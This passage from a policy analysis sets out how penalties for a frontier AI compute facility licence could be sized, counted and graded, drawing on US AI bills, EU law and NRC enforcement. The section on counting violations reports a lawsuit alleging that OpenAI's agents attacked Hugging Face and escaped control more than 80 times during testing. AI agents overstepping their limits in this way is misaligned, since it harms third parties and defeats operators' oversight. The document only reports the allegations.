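The last distortion comes from caps on total turnover. A specialist reaches its cap sooner than a diversified company that commits the same violation, so it pays less and has less reason to obey. A cap can also encourage companies to stay specialized. The stand-alone operator in the worked example illustrates this distortion, which is the most serious of the three for a facility licence.

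A ceiling based on turnover does not reflect how much harm a violation could cause. If thieves stole the same model from Microsoft or from a small cloud company, the danger to the public would be the same, but the small company's maximum penalty might be a hundredth of Microsoft's.

The main argument for basing the cap on revenue is that revenue appears in audited accounts, whereas estimates of the gain from 60 days of early operation differed by a factor of about seven. Profit would be a poor substitute, because a loss-making company such as CoreWeave would have a cap of zero.

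Revenue is also a rough guide to what a company can pay, which is Polinsky and Shavell's reason for letting fines rise with wealth.

Much of the criticism also applies less when turnover only caps the penalty than when it determines the amount. The cartel in the example raises its price because each extra dollar of revenue increases its fine. A regulator that bases the penalty on the gain and uses turnover only as a limit creates no such incentive unless the penalty reaches the limit. But this defense fails when the limit is too low, as it often is for specialists.

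It is probably best to keep the turnover cap, add a second cap based on the gain from the violation, and apply whichever is higher. For example, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which covers insider trading and market manipulation, requires member states to set maximum fines of at least three times the profit gained or loss avoided, where regulators can determine it. For the most serious violations by companies, the maximum must also be at least 15% of turnover.

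In the worked example, a cap of three times the gain would be $1.8 billion for either owner, which is enough to deter violations if the regulator catches at least a third of them. For violations that it catches only one time in ten, the cap would have to be at least ten times the gain.

A gain-based cap brings back the difficulty of proving the gain, so the law could also set a minimum ceiling based on the facility's capacity. At $3 million per megawatt, a one-gigawatt facility would have a ceiling of at least $3 billion, regardless of who owned it or how little it earned the previous year. Regulators can easily check a facility's capacity, and an operator would find it hard to move that capacity to another subsidiary. The ceiling might still exceed what a stand-alone company could pay, but the regulator could consider that when setting the actual penalty.

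## Counting violations and charging by the day

A cap on the penalty per violation limits the total only if the law also defines what counts as one violation. Suppose an operator fails to check the identity of 20 new customers and serves them for 60 days, and the law allows up to $1 million per violation. If the whole failure counts as one violation, the operator owes at most $1 million. If each customer counts separately, the maximum is $20 million, and if each day counts as well, it is $1.2 billion.

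A legislature has to define what counts as one violation and when the daily count starts and stops. It also has to decide whether to cap the total penalty and whether to allow a cure period, in which operators can fix a violation without paying. US frontier AI laws and bills differ widely on these points.

### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law expressly treats each day as a separate violation, so a developer that publishes its safety framework a year late may owe no more than one that publishes a day late. Illinois's SB 315 was still awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared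 the three state measures with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The forum described the federal draft's penalty structure as different from the states', which suggests that Illinois doesn't count days either.

The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. In July its sponsors turned part of the draft into a stand-alone bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the $1 million rate and adds two daily penalties. A large developer that operated a frontier model without registering would owe $10,000 a day, and anyone who violated an emergency order suspending or restricting a model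 would owe up to $10 million a day.

Even $1 million a day is modest for the companies with the most duties under the bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the top tier covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. That averages more than $9 million a day, so a $1 million daily penalty would raise their daily spending by about 11% at most.

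Some Senate bills set minimums instead. Senator Mark Warner's S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would charge at least $100,000 for each day a model was on the market in violation of the bill's testing rules. S.2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would charge at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system outside the federal testing program. A bill from Warner and Senator Brian Schatz would reportedly charge $250,000 a day. A minimum prevents a court from reducing the penalty to a token sum, but it also applies to trivial violations.

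None of these bills is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors when it was proposed on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for S.5061 and no action after its introduction.

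If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would largely displace the three state laws. Its sponsors' summary lists all three as targets of a clause that bars states from setting their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. State attorneys general could still sue for the federal penalty, but not over violations that the US attorney general was already pursuing in court. That limit would keep a developer from paying the same penalty twice.

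### What counts as one violation

The federal bills are clear about counting days but much less clear about what counts as a single violation. The FRONTIER Act would require a transparency report, covering about ten topics, for every new or substantially modified frontier model. If a developer released two models and left three topics out of each report, it might have committed one, two or six violations. Over 60 days, the maximum penalty would be $60 million, $120 million or $360 million, respectively.

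Two penalties can also apply to the same failure. Operating without registration carries the $10,000 daily charge, but the registration duty is in a section whose violations generally carry up to $1 million a day. A court would probably apply the more specific charge, though one more sentence in the bill could settle the matter. S.5061, by contrast, requires providers to register their models, but its daily penalty applies only to the separate duty to give the National Security Agency access before release.

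California's lawsuit over the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much a penalty can depend on the unit used to count violations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI responded that it has strengthened its safeguards and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

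The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, possibly because SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control were a violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, and OpenAI had misled a million, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

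California courts have accepted very high violation counts. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted more than 200,000 misleading communications.

A penalty that depends on how violations are counted is hard to predict, and an operator can't be deterred by a total it doesn't foresee. A facility licence should define the unit of violation in advance, and the number of units should rise with the operator's gain. For customer checks, that unit is the customer. For turbines, it is probably the megawatt, because a charge per turbine would encourage operators to install fewer, larger ones.

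Capacity is also the best unit for penalizing an early start. In the worked example, the $40 million a day needed to deter the operator equals $40,000 per megawatt per day. Charging by the megawatt would keep the penalty the same whether the operator called its campus one site or ten.

### When the count starts and stops

Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and the developer reports the theft 60 days after discovering it. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the report is due within 15 days, so it is 45 days late and the maximum penalty is $45 million. The FRONTIER Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours, which raises the maximum to $57 million.

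Both deadlines depend on what the developer knows. The draft's deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" the incident, and the FRONTIER Act's from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The FRONTIER Act's wording makes it harder to delay a report by claiming that an investigation is still under way. But neither deadline starts if a developer doesn't know about an incident because it wasn't looking for one. According to the California complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A licence could instead set the deadline to run from when a reasonably careful operator would have known of the incident.

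The date on which the daily count ends can matter even more. Suppose an operator fails to report a 58-day training run before it starts, and the regulator discovers the failure two years after the notice was due. At $1 million a day, the penalty is $58 million if the violation ends with the run. If the violation continues until the operator gives notice, the penalty has reached $730 million by the time of discovery. The earlier estimate of the penalty needed to deter this type of violation was $500 million, so only the second way of counting makes the penalty high enough.

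Counting days until the operator gives notice also makes the penalty larger for violations that take longer to find. This only partly replaces a detection multiplier, because some violations are never found. It also gives the operator a reason to report the violation, since each day of delay increases the penalty.

An operator should be able to stop the count of violation days by its own actions. S.5061 gets this wrong by tying the penalty to something the agency does. It requires a provider to give the National Security Agency early access to a model, but the daily penalty runs while the model is on the market without "voluntary security guidance" that the agency issues. On a literal reading, a provider could hand over its model and still owe $100,000 a day until the agency sent its guidance. For a facility licence, the count should stop when the operator shuts down or submits proof that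 it has met the condition, provided the proof turns out to be sound, so that the operator doesn't pay for the weeks an inspector takes to review it.

### Time to cure

S.5061 also has a cure period. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the provider and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the agency access to it. The bill doesn't address the penalty for days before the cure, but the natural reading is that a provider that cures in time pays nothing.

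A rule like that would remove nearly all deterrence from a facility licence. In the worked example, suppose the regulator discovers the early start on day 20 and sends a notice. The operator keeps running for the seven days allowed, then shuts down. It has earned $270 million and owes no penalty. Raising the daily penalty to $100 million would not change this, because the operator could still avoid it by shutting down within seven days of the notice.

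Some violations can't be cured. A developer that published a model's weights without prior testing could not withdraw them, because anyone might already have a copy. S.5061's cure period would be useless to that developer, though one that sold access through its own servers could quickly switch the model off.

Cure periods are still useful because they get small problems fixed quickly and save the regulator the cost of a lawsuit over something like a missing page in a water-use report. They also protect operators that have misread a new rule. A licence could allow each operator one cure period for late or incomplete paperwork, and none for security failures or unapproved operation. Fixing those more serious violations should stop the daily count but not cancel the days already counted.

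The FRONTIER Act attaches no cure period to its ordinary $1 million penalties. The Commerce Secretary must generally offer a developer a chance to cure before issuing a provisional emergency order, unless the danger is too imminent. A chance to cure makes more sense for these orders because they are meant to stop a danger, and are unnecessary once the developer has removed it.

### The Southaven case

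The penalties Mississippi is seeking from MZX Tech, SpaceX's subsidiary in Southaven, show how daily counting works. The fullest account is Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). Earlier in the year, MZX Tech had asked the state's environmental agency for permits to build on its land there, which includes the site of a planned $20 billion data center. Officials learned at a July meeting that construction had already begun and affected about 30 acres.

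Inspectors visited the next day, July 16. They found that the company had taken no steps to protect the storm drains at a former training facility beside Horn Lake Creek and had no controls around the storm inlets at the data center site on Stateline Road. Construction at the data center site seemed to have started around the beginning of 2026, although the property's last stormwater permit for construction had expired in 2023.

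On August 10, the agency sent its two notices, each at the maximum of $25,000 a day. On October 22, SpaceX disclosed that the total could be $6.1 million and said it hoped to resolve everything in a single agreed order.

Nobody has publicly explained the $6.1 million figure. It would cover 244 days at one site or 122 days at each of two. The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX facing $6.1 million in penalties for potential environmental violations* refers to three sites, so the figure may include something besides the two notices. The table shows the maximum penalty for several plausible counts, assuming that work at both sites began on January 1 and continued without a permit.

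| Last day counted | One site | Two sites |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 (inspection) | $4.9 million | $9.9 million |
| August 10 (notices) | $5.6 million | $11.1 million |
| October 22 (SpaceX's disclosure) | $7.4 million | $14.8 million |

None of these counts produces $6.1 million. The company may have used a later starting date, or may expect the state to accept less than the maximum.

Any of these sums would be small compared with the cost of waiting. If SpaceX had already invested $1 billion in the project and needed a 10% annual return, each day of delay would cost about $274,000, or 11 times the $25,000 daily penalty for one site. The true figure depends on how much SpaceX had spent by then, but at the same rate of return, the penalty would exceed the cost of delay only if the company had invested less than about $90 million.

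The NAACP filed a separate lawsuit over the gas turbines in April under the federal Clean Air Act. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown rejected the state's exemption for the 69 turbines and confirmed in the same ruling that the NAACP can sue under the Act. The judge has not yet decided whether the company broke the law, and the state says it will wait for the litigation to end before reviewing its policies.

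The Clean Air Act allows penalties of more than $120,000 a day for each violation, including in lawsuits brought by private groups. If the whole power plant counted as one violation, the maximum penalty for 60 days would be about $7 million. If each of the 69 turbines counted separately, it would be nearly $500 million. The starting date is also disputable, because the state told the company in 2025 that it could run the turbines without a permit. A court might reasonably charge much less for days before the ruling than for days after it.

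### Sixty days at each rate

The table compares these laws by applying their rates to the early start in the worked example, though most of the laws would not cover it. It treats the 60 days as one continuing violation at one facility.

| Law or bill | Rate | Penalty for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 a day | $600,000 |
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million |
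| RAISE Act, first violation | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million |
| Mississippi stormwater permits | Up to $25,000 a day | Up to $1.5 million |
| S.5061 (Warner) | At least $100,000 a day | At least $6 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill, as reported | $250,000 a day | $15 million |
| Great American AI Act draft; FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $60 million |
| S.2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | At least $1 million a day | At least $60 million |
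| FRONTIER Act, violating an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day | Up to $600 million |
| Needed to deter, if p = 1/4 | $40 million a day | $2.4 billion |

The facility earns $10 million a day, so a penalty of $1 million a day works like a 10% tax on illegal operation, and the operator pays it only if caught. The ratio stays the same however long the violation lasts. After a year, the penalty would be $365 million, but the operator would have earned $3.65 billion. A daily penalty keeps up with the earnings from a continuing violation only if the daily rate is high enough.

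US nuclear law also sets its maximum penalty per violation per day. Fixed daily rates like these suit a regulator that deals with companies of similar size, but a frontier facility licence would need a rate tied to capacity or to the operator's daily gain. If the legislature also wants to cap the total, it should use the ceiling based on turnover or gain from the previous section, not a limit on the number of days. With a 30-day limit, for example, an operator would face no further penalty for continuing a violation after the thirtieth day.

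### Charging until the operator obeys

The penalties described so far all punish past violations. The EU's periodic penalty payment instead charges a company for each further day that it defies an order.

Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the European Commission can charge a very large platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it defies certain orders or withholds information. Once the company complies, the Commission can reduce the total, so the company still has a reason to comply after a large sum has built up.

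The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is closer to a facility licence. It covers technology companies that European banks and insurers depend on, and in November 2025 the supervisors put the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on their list of critical suppliers. A supplier that refuses information or an inspection has at least 30 days to comply. After that, it faces a daily charge of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

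These charges don't need a detection multiplier. The regulator already knows about the violation and is watching to see whether it stops, so a penalty for each further day is almost certain. In the worked example, a charge for future days only has to exceed the $10 million the facility earns each day, whereas a penalty for past days had to be $40 million.

| Daily charge | Parent with $100 billion turnover | Stand-alone company with $5 billion |
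|---|---|---|
| 5% of daily turnover (Digital Services Act) | $13.7 million | $685,000 |
| 1% of daily turnover (DORA) | $2.7 million | $137,000 |

Only the 5% charge would make the large parent stop running the facility. The stand-alone company would keep running it at either rate, for the same reason that a turnover cap fails to deter that company. A licence should therefore set the daily charge above the facility's daily profit, whoever owns it.

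A daily charge can be too low to make a company comply, as Microsoft's dispute with the Commission shows. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information to make their products work with Windows. Microsoft didn't fully comply, and in 2006 the Commission charged it €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days. That was about a twentieth of the company's daily profit. Microsoft held out until October 2007. The Commission charged it another €899 million for the later period, and a court reduced that amount to €860 million.

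The FRONTIER Act's penalty for violating an emergency order is the nearest American equivalent. Its maximum of $10 million a day would only just cancel the profit in the worked example. The US attorney general would have to sue to collect it, but the court would also have to order the violator to comply. The order would bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer violate it, so a data center operator that knowingly kept running a suspended model for a customer could owe the penalty too.

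A periodic charge for future days can't replace penalties for the past. If the regulator discovered the early start on day 50 and ordered the facility to close, an operator that obeyed at once would pay no periodic charge and keep $500 million. The regulator needs to penalize those 50 days at the full $40 million a day, $2 billion in total, and then charge perhaps $15 million for every day the facility stays open after the order.

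## Grading violations by severity: the nuclear model

A daily charge reflects how long a violation lasted but not how dangerous it was. Running a data center for 60 days with an uncertified security system is less dangerous than running it that long with none. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, fuel plants and smaller users of radioactive material such as hospitals, has a detailed method for making such distinctions. It has published an enforcement policy since 1980. Its commissioners approved the latest revision in November 2025 (Morgan Lewis, *SECY-24-0009 Explained*, 2025), and the revision took effect on February 27, 2026 (NRC, 2026).

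### The four severity levels

In *SECY-24-0009*, the commission's chairman, Wright, voted for a text that defines each severity level by the consequences a violation had or could have had.

| Level | Actual or possible consequences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | Someone steals a Category 1 quantity of radioactive material, the most dangerous class |
| II | Significant | Two workers at an isotope plant receive two to three times the annual radiation limit |
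| III | Moderate | A university throws a dose of a radium drug into the ordinary trash |
| IV | Little or none, but more than a minor concern | A manufacturer fails to test sealed radioactive sources for leaks on schedule |

The level I example comes from changes the NRC proposed in 2025, which PRIA's *NRC Clarifies What Counts as a Radioactive Materials Security Slipup* summarizes. The isotope plant belongs to Curium, whose case appears in full below. Saint Louis University threw away the radium, according to the NRC's *2025 Materials Action*. The manufacturer was Alcoa, whose case the law firm Van Ness Feldman describes.

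The NRC considers a penalty for every violation at levels I to III. It usually just records a level IV violation, provided the licensee fixes the problem. Licensees must also correct minor violations, which rank below level IV, but inspectors don't normally document them.

The NRC judges a violation's potential for harm by how much protection was left. It treats the potential as substantial if only luck kept a worker's radiation dose under the legal limit, and as low if at least one reliable barrier remained.

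### What raises the level

Besides actual and possible consequences, the NRC considers whether the violation hindered its oversight and whether it was willful.

A licensee can hinder oversight by giving false information, failing to report an event or changing its operations without approval. The 2026 revision added a test for when a licensee's officials obstruct an inspection or a licensing decision. The violation is typically at least level III if the NRC would probably have decided differently without the obstruction, and level IV otherwise.

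A willful violation, meaning one committed deliberately or with careless disregard for the rules, is also typically at least level III under the revision. In the vote *SECY-24-0009*, another commissioner, Crowell (2025), wanted to tie severity as closely as possible to risk, but accepted that the NRC should treat a willful violation very differently from one that a licensee discovers in good faith.

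Willfulness can raise a violation's severity level, as it did for Metro Cardiovascular Diagnostics, a medical practice in Missouri. One of its technologists went more than three years without wearing a device that measures radiation exposure, and failed to check and record patients' doses on two days. The NRC called these failures a relatively low safety concern in its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties*, but still graded them at level III because they were deliberate.

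The NRC also considers any economic advantage when it grades a willful violation. The normal calculation otherwise leaves out the gain, so a licensee that made millions from a violation faces the same base penalty as one that made nothing.

### The base penalty

The base penalty depends on the severity level and the type of licensee. The table applies the percentages for each level to the dollar amounts in the August 2024 edition of the NRC policy.

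| Type of licensee | Level I (100%) | Level II (80%) | Level III (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | $360,000 | $288,000 | $180,000 |
| Plants with the more sensitive nuclear fuel materials | $180,000 | $144,000 | $90,000 |
| Other fuel plants and industrial processors | $90,000 | $72,000 | $45,000 |
| Test reactors, industrial radiographers and other large users | $36,000 | $28,800 | $18,000 |
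| Hospitals, universities and other small users | $18,000 | $14,400 | $9,000 |

The NRC sets the reactor amount by rounding the statutory maximum down to a multiple of $10,000. That maximum rose from $362,814 to $372,240 per violation per day in January 2025, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Screw-Ups Now Cost $372K Per Day Thanks*, and the NRC left it unchanged in 2026, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*. The rounding rule now implies $370,000 for a reactor, but penalties in December 2025 and February 2026 still matched the table above.

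The type of licensee changes the base penalty by a factor of 20, while raising the severity from level III to level I only doubles it. A moderate violation at a reactor therefore costs ten times as much as the most serious violation at a hospital. The NRC varies penalties by licensee mainly because an accident involving more nuclear material could do more harm, and secondarily because larger licensees can pay more. But when the most serious violation costs only twice as much as a moderate one, an operator has little incentive to choose the less dangerous of the two.

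The rule for lost or dumped radioactive material follows deterrence theory more closely. The NRC sets the base penalty at about three times the average cost of legal disposal. A penalty of that size is enough to deter dumping under the condition F ≥ G/p if the agency catches at least a third of cases.

The NRC may fine a licensee for extra days of a violation of level III or worse if the licensee knew about it, had a clear chance to correct it and didn't. It doesn't automatically multiply a penalty by the number of days.

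### Credit for finding and fixing the problem

The NRC then decides whether to drop the base penalty, keep it or double it:

1. It checks the licensee's record. If a level III violation was not willful, and the licensee has had no enforcement action at levels I to III (or the equivalent for reactors) in the past two years or since the second-to-last inspection, whichever period is longer, the NRC skips the next step.
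2. It decides whether the licensee deserves credit for finding the problem. A licensee that discovers a problem in its own audit, before any harm occurs, normally gets credit. If an inspector finds the problem, the licensee gets credit only if it could not reasonably have found it sooner.
3. It decides whether the licensee corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly, including the underlying cause.
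4. It can raise or lower the result for unusual circumstances, but not above the statutory maximum.

| Violation | Good correction | Poor correction |
|---|---|---|
| Level III, not willful, clean recent record | No penalty | Base penalty |
| Any other, with credit for finding it | No penalty | Base penalty |
| Any other, without credit for finding it | Base penalty | Double |

Metro got no credit for identifying the violations, because NRC investigators had uncovered them. It also got no credit for corrective action, because although the practice promised several specific changes at a meeting, its follow-up email mentioned only that its owner would take personal responsibility. The NRC doubled the $9,000 base penalty for each of two level III items, for a total of $36,000.

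Doubling adds little to the penalty for the worst violations at reactors. Twice the level I amount would be $720,000, but the law caps the penalty at $372,240 per violation per day. A reactor operator that neither found nor fixed a level I violation would therefore pay at most 3% more than one that fixed it promptly, unless the NRC charged for additional days.

The credits also cause trouble when a violation is profitable. An operator that finds and fixes its own violation normally pays nothing and keeps whatever it gained. That may be acceptable for a hospital that discovers a gap in its records, but a data center operator could start up 60 days early, earn $600 million, then claim to discover the violation, close the security gap and keep the money. The NRC could use its discretion to penalize such an operator, but a licensing law shouldn't depend on that. An operator that confesses should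 still give up at least its whole gain, as the theory of self-reporting implies.

### The Curium case

Curium makes radioactive drugs in Noblesville, Indiana. On April 8, 2025, two of its workers took a container of radioactive waste out of its shielding and stayed in the area for 20 minutes. Radiation levels exceeded 1,000 roentgens an hour, at least a hundred times what their instrument could reliably measure. The company had set their alarms to a level that the whole work area already exceeded, so the alarms didn't help either.

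One worker received 13.8 rem for the year and the other 9.9 rem, when the legal limit was 5 rem. The first worker also received 240 rem to the skin of the lower legs or feet, nearly five times the limit for skin. Neither reported any immediate effects.

The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2025) sets out how the agency arrived at a penalty:

1. **Severity.** It found six violations, including missing labels, inadequate radiation surveys and incomplete audits. It grouped them into a single level II problem because the workers' actual doses had far exceeded the limits.
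2. **Base penalty.** The amount was $72,000, which is 80% of $90,000, the amount for industrial processors.
3. **Finding the problem.** Curium got no credit, because the violations came to light only through the accident and the inspection that followed.
4. **Fixing the problem.** Curium got credit for a long list of changes, including labeling every waste container and replacing containers before they were full.
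5. **Result.** With credit for only the correction, the penalty stayed at $72,000.

The NRC decided this case in December 2025, but the steps are the same under the 2026 revision. If Curium had found the problems in an audit before anyone was hurt, and had fixed them as well as it did, it would probably have paid nothing. If it had corrected them poorly after the accident, it would have owed $144,000. Without grouping, six separate penalties of $72,000 would have come to $432,000.

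### Colors for reactor findings

For most violations at power reactors, the NRC estimates how much the problem increased the risk of an accident or security failure, and gives the finding a color instead of a severity level. The August 2024 edition of the policy defined green as very low significance, white as low to moderate, yellow as substantial and red as high. The 2026 revision removed these descriptions, and the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists new definitions of white and yellow among its changes.

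A color-coded finding normally brings no fine, but one above green leads to a formal notice and can lead to extra inspections. In March 2026, for example, the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina received a white finding for poor maintenance of an emergency pump, and the NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) mentions no penalty. The NRC still assigns severity levels to reactor violations that were willful, hindered its oversight or had actual consequences for safety or security.

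### Penalties in 2025

In 2025 the NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions, meaning those for more serious violations. In 56 of them, or 79%, it issued a notice without a penalty. It proposed 12 penalties totaling $203,400, an average of about $17,000, and none was for a reactor. Curium and Metro accounted for more than half of the total. These figures come from Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*.

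The year before was similar, with 14 penalties totaling $188,000, all for users of nuclear materials. In its *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024, the NRC described the large share of notices issued without penalties as a positive outcome, saying it shows that most licensees find and correct their own violations. The share is large partly because the NRC's rules waive the penalty for licensees that do so.

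The absence of reactor penalties is also weak evidence of how well reactors complied, since the color system diverts most of their violations from fines. Even violations with severity levels often led to no penalty. For example, an operator on duty in the control room at Arkansas Nuclear One repeatedly visited websites unrelated to work. The NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions* lists this as a level III violation with a notice and no penalty.

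Some reactor penalties are larger. In 2019 the NRC proposed a $232,000 penalty against Florida Power and Light for a level II violation of rules that protect employees, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*.

### Do such small fines deter?

These fines may be too small to matter. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt reactor running at full power brings in $1.2 million a day. The $372,240 maximum is 31% of that, or about seven and a half hours of revenue. The penalty proposed against Florida Power and Light equals less than five hours of revenue, and the average penalty in 2025 equals about 20 minutes.

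Most of a reactor's costs continue while it is shut down, so an operator that closes for a day loses nearly all of that day's revenue. An operator that broke a rule to avoid a one-day closure could gain about three times the maximum daily penalty. The fine alone would not deter that operator, even if detection were certain.

The other possibility is that the fine mainly signals that something is wrong, and operators fear the other consequences that accompany it. The NRC can order a reactor to close. At the same assumed price, a ten-day shutdown would cost $12 million in revenue, or 32 times the maximum penalty for one day. Such losses count toward F in the condition F ≥ G/p, so the fine can be small if these losses are large.

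Even the best-performing reactors receive thousands of hours of inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Five of the 95 reactors fell into the second performance category for 2025 because they had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve. At Quad Cities, in Illinois, the NRC waived any penalty for six apparent violations after the operator agreed to wide-ranging corrections.

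The NRC's policy is that a fine shouldn't put a licensee out of business or leave it unable to operate safely, so when the NRC wants to stop an activity, it issues an order instead.

The inspection results are consistent with this second explanation but don't prove it. In 2025 the NRC carried out 156 security inspections at nuclear power plants, which led to 59 findings of very low significance and two escalated actions. Operators may take security seriously, or the NRC may grade leniently, since it assigns the grades itself.

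Curium's history is evidence that closer oversight without a fine can fail. In June 2024 the company settled an earlier case, involving ten apparent violations and contamination across a site, by promising wide-ranging corrections, and the NRC imposed no penalty. Less than ten months later, the two workers in Noblesville received their excessive doses. The incidents were different, and a fine in 2024 might not have prevented the second one, but the settlement didn't fix the company's safety problems.

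For reactors, the second explanation seems more convincing, because shutdowns are expensive and inspectors are often present. It is weaker for small users of radioactive material, because they are inspected far less. Even for them, the threat of losing the licence matters more than the fine. Metro had not paid its $36,000 fine by March 2026, and the NRC's *2026 Materials Actions* warns that the agency may suspend or revoke Metro's licence.

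A compute regulator could therefore copy the NRC's small fines only if it also had frequent inspections and a credible power to close a facility. Without them, it would need penalties large enough to deter on their own.

### An illustrative scale for a compute licence

The following illustrative scale applies the NRC's approach to the four licence duties from the first section. No government has adopted it.

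| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Hides a run, and the model then causes serious harm | Deliberately hides a run | Carelessly fails to report a run | Reports accurately but a few days late |
| Check customers | Skips the check, and the customer uses the chips to cause serious harm | Rents tens of thousands of chips to a shell company without checking it | Skips the check on a large customer that turns out to be legitimate | Completes the check but loses a document |
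| Protect chips and model weights | Thieves copy the weights because a required safeguard was off | Leaves the weights exposed for months, with no known theft | Leaves one safeguard off for a few days while others still work | Reviews access logs late |
| Get approval before operating | Starts up without working security, and a theft follows | Starts up without working security | Starts up with working but uncertified security | Has approval but files a final document late |

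Each level needs a dollar amount, and it makes sense to tie this to the facility's capacity, much as the NRC ties its penalties to the type of licensee. The amounts could be $1 million per megawatt for level I, $300,000 for level II, $50,000 for level III and $1,000 for level IV. For a one-gigawatt facility, that is $1 billion, $300 million, $50 million and $1 million. The penalty for a level I violation is then 20 times that for level III, compared with twice under the NRC's scale.

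The regulator should add the severity amount to the gain-based penalty, G/p. In the worked example, G/p is $667 million if the regulator catches 90% of early starts. An operator with working but uncertified security would owe $717 million, and one with no security would owe $967 million.

Because of the $250 million difference, even an operator that has decided to start early has a reason to install the $100 million security system. If the law instead charged the higher of G/p and the severity amount, both operators would owe $667 million and that reason would disappear.

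Credits for finding and for fixing a violation should apply only to the severity amount. An operator that earned neither credit would pay double that amount. An operator that found, reported and fixed its own violation would owe no severity amount. The regulator could also waive the detection multiplier, so that the operator owed only its gain from the violation.

### Where the analogy fails

The one-gigawatt data center in the worked example takes in $32.9 million a day, about 27 times the revenue of a reactor of the same capacity. A $372,240 penalty equals about 31% of the reactor's daily revenue but only about 16 minutes of the data center's. To reach 31% of the data center's daily revenue, the daily maximum would have to be about $10 million, which is still only a quarter of the $40 million a day needed in the worked example.

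AI regulators also lack a unit of danger comparable to the rem. The NRC could show that Curium's workers had exceeded a numerical limit, but nobody can measure how much danger an operator creates by leaving model weights exposed for a month. Grading would depend more on judgment, so operators would have more room to dispute it. It would help if regulators published many examples in advance, as the NRC does.

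Correcting a violation also does less good after a theft. A company can put a radioactive container back behind its shielding, but an operator can't recover every copy of stolen model weights. Fixing the weakness can only prevent later thefts, so it should not cancel the penalty for the first one.

The NRC holds licensees responsible for violations by their contractors, but a data center's customers aren't its contractors, and the operator may have little idea what they are training. The NRC also doesn't normally cite a licensee for failing to report an event it didn't know about. In a compute licence, that rule would give operators a reason not to check how customers use the chips, so the licence should also require some monitoring.

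Finally, the NRC already has a large inspection staff. If 50 frontier facilities each needed 3,000 hours of inspection a year, and an inspector could spend 1,500 hours a year on site, an AI regulator would need 100 inspectors. They would have to understand both data center security and AI training, and the companies they inspected would probably offer them much higher salaries.

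## Making the penalty hold up in court and get paid

An operator has little reason to fear a penalty it expects to overturn, delay for years or be unable to pay. In the worked example, a $600 million gain calls for a $2.4 billion penalty, because the regulator catches only one early start in four. An operator is sure to go to court over a penalty four times its gain.

### Excessive fines

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep it all. The Court ruled that taking the whole sum would fail the test. The money was lawful, he could have taken it abroad if he had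 reported it, and the sentencing guidelines capped the fine at $5,000. The Court also thought the harm was slight, since an undetected offense would have deprived the government only of the information that the cash had left the country.

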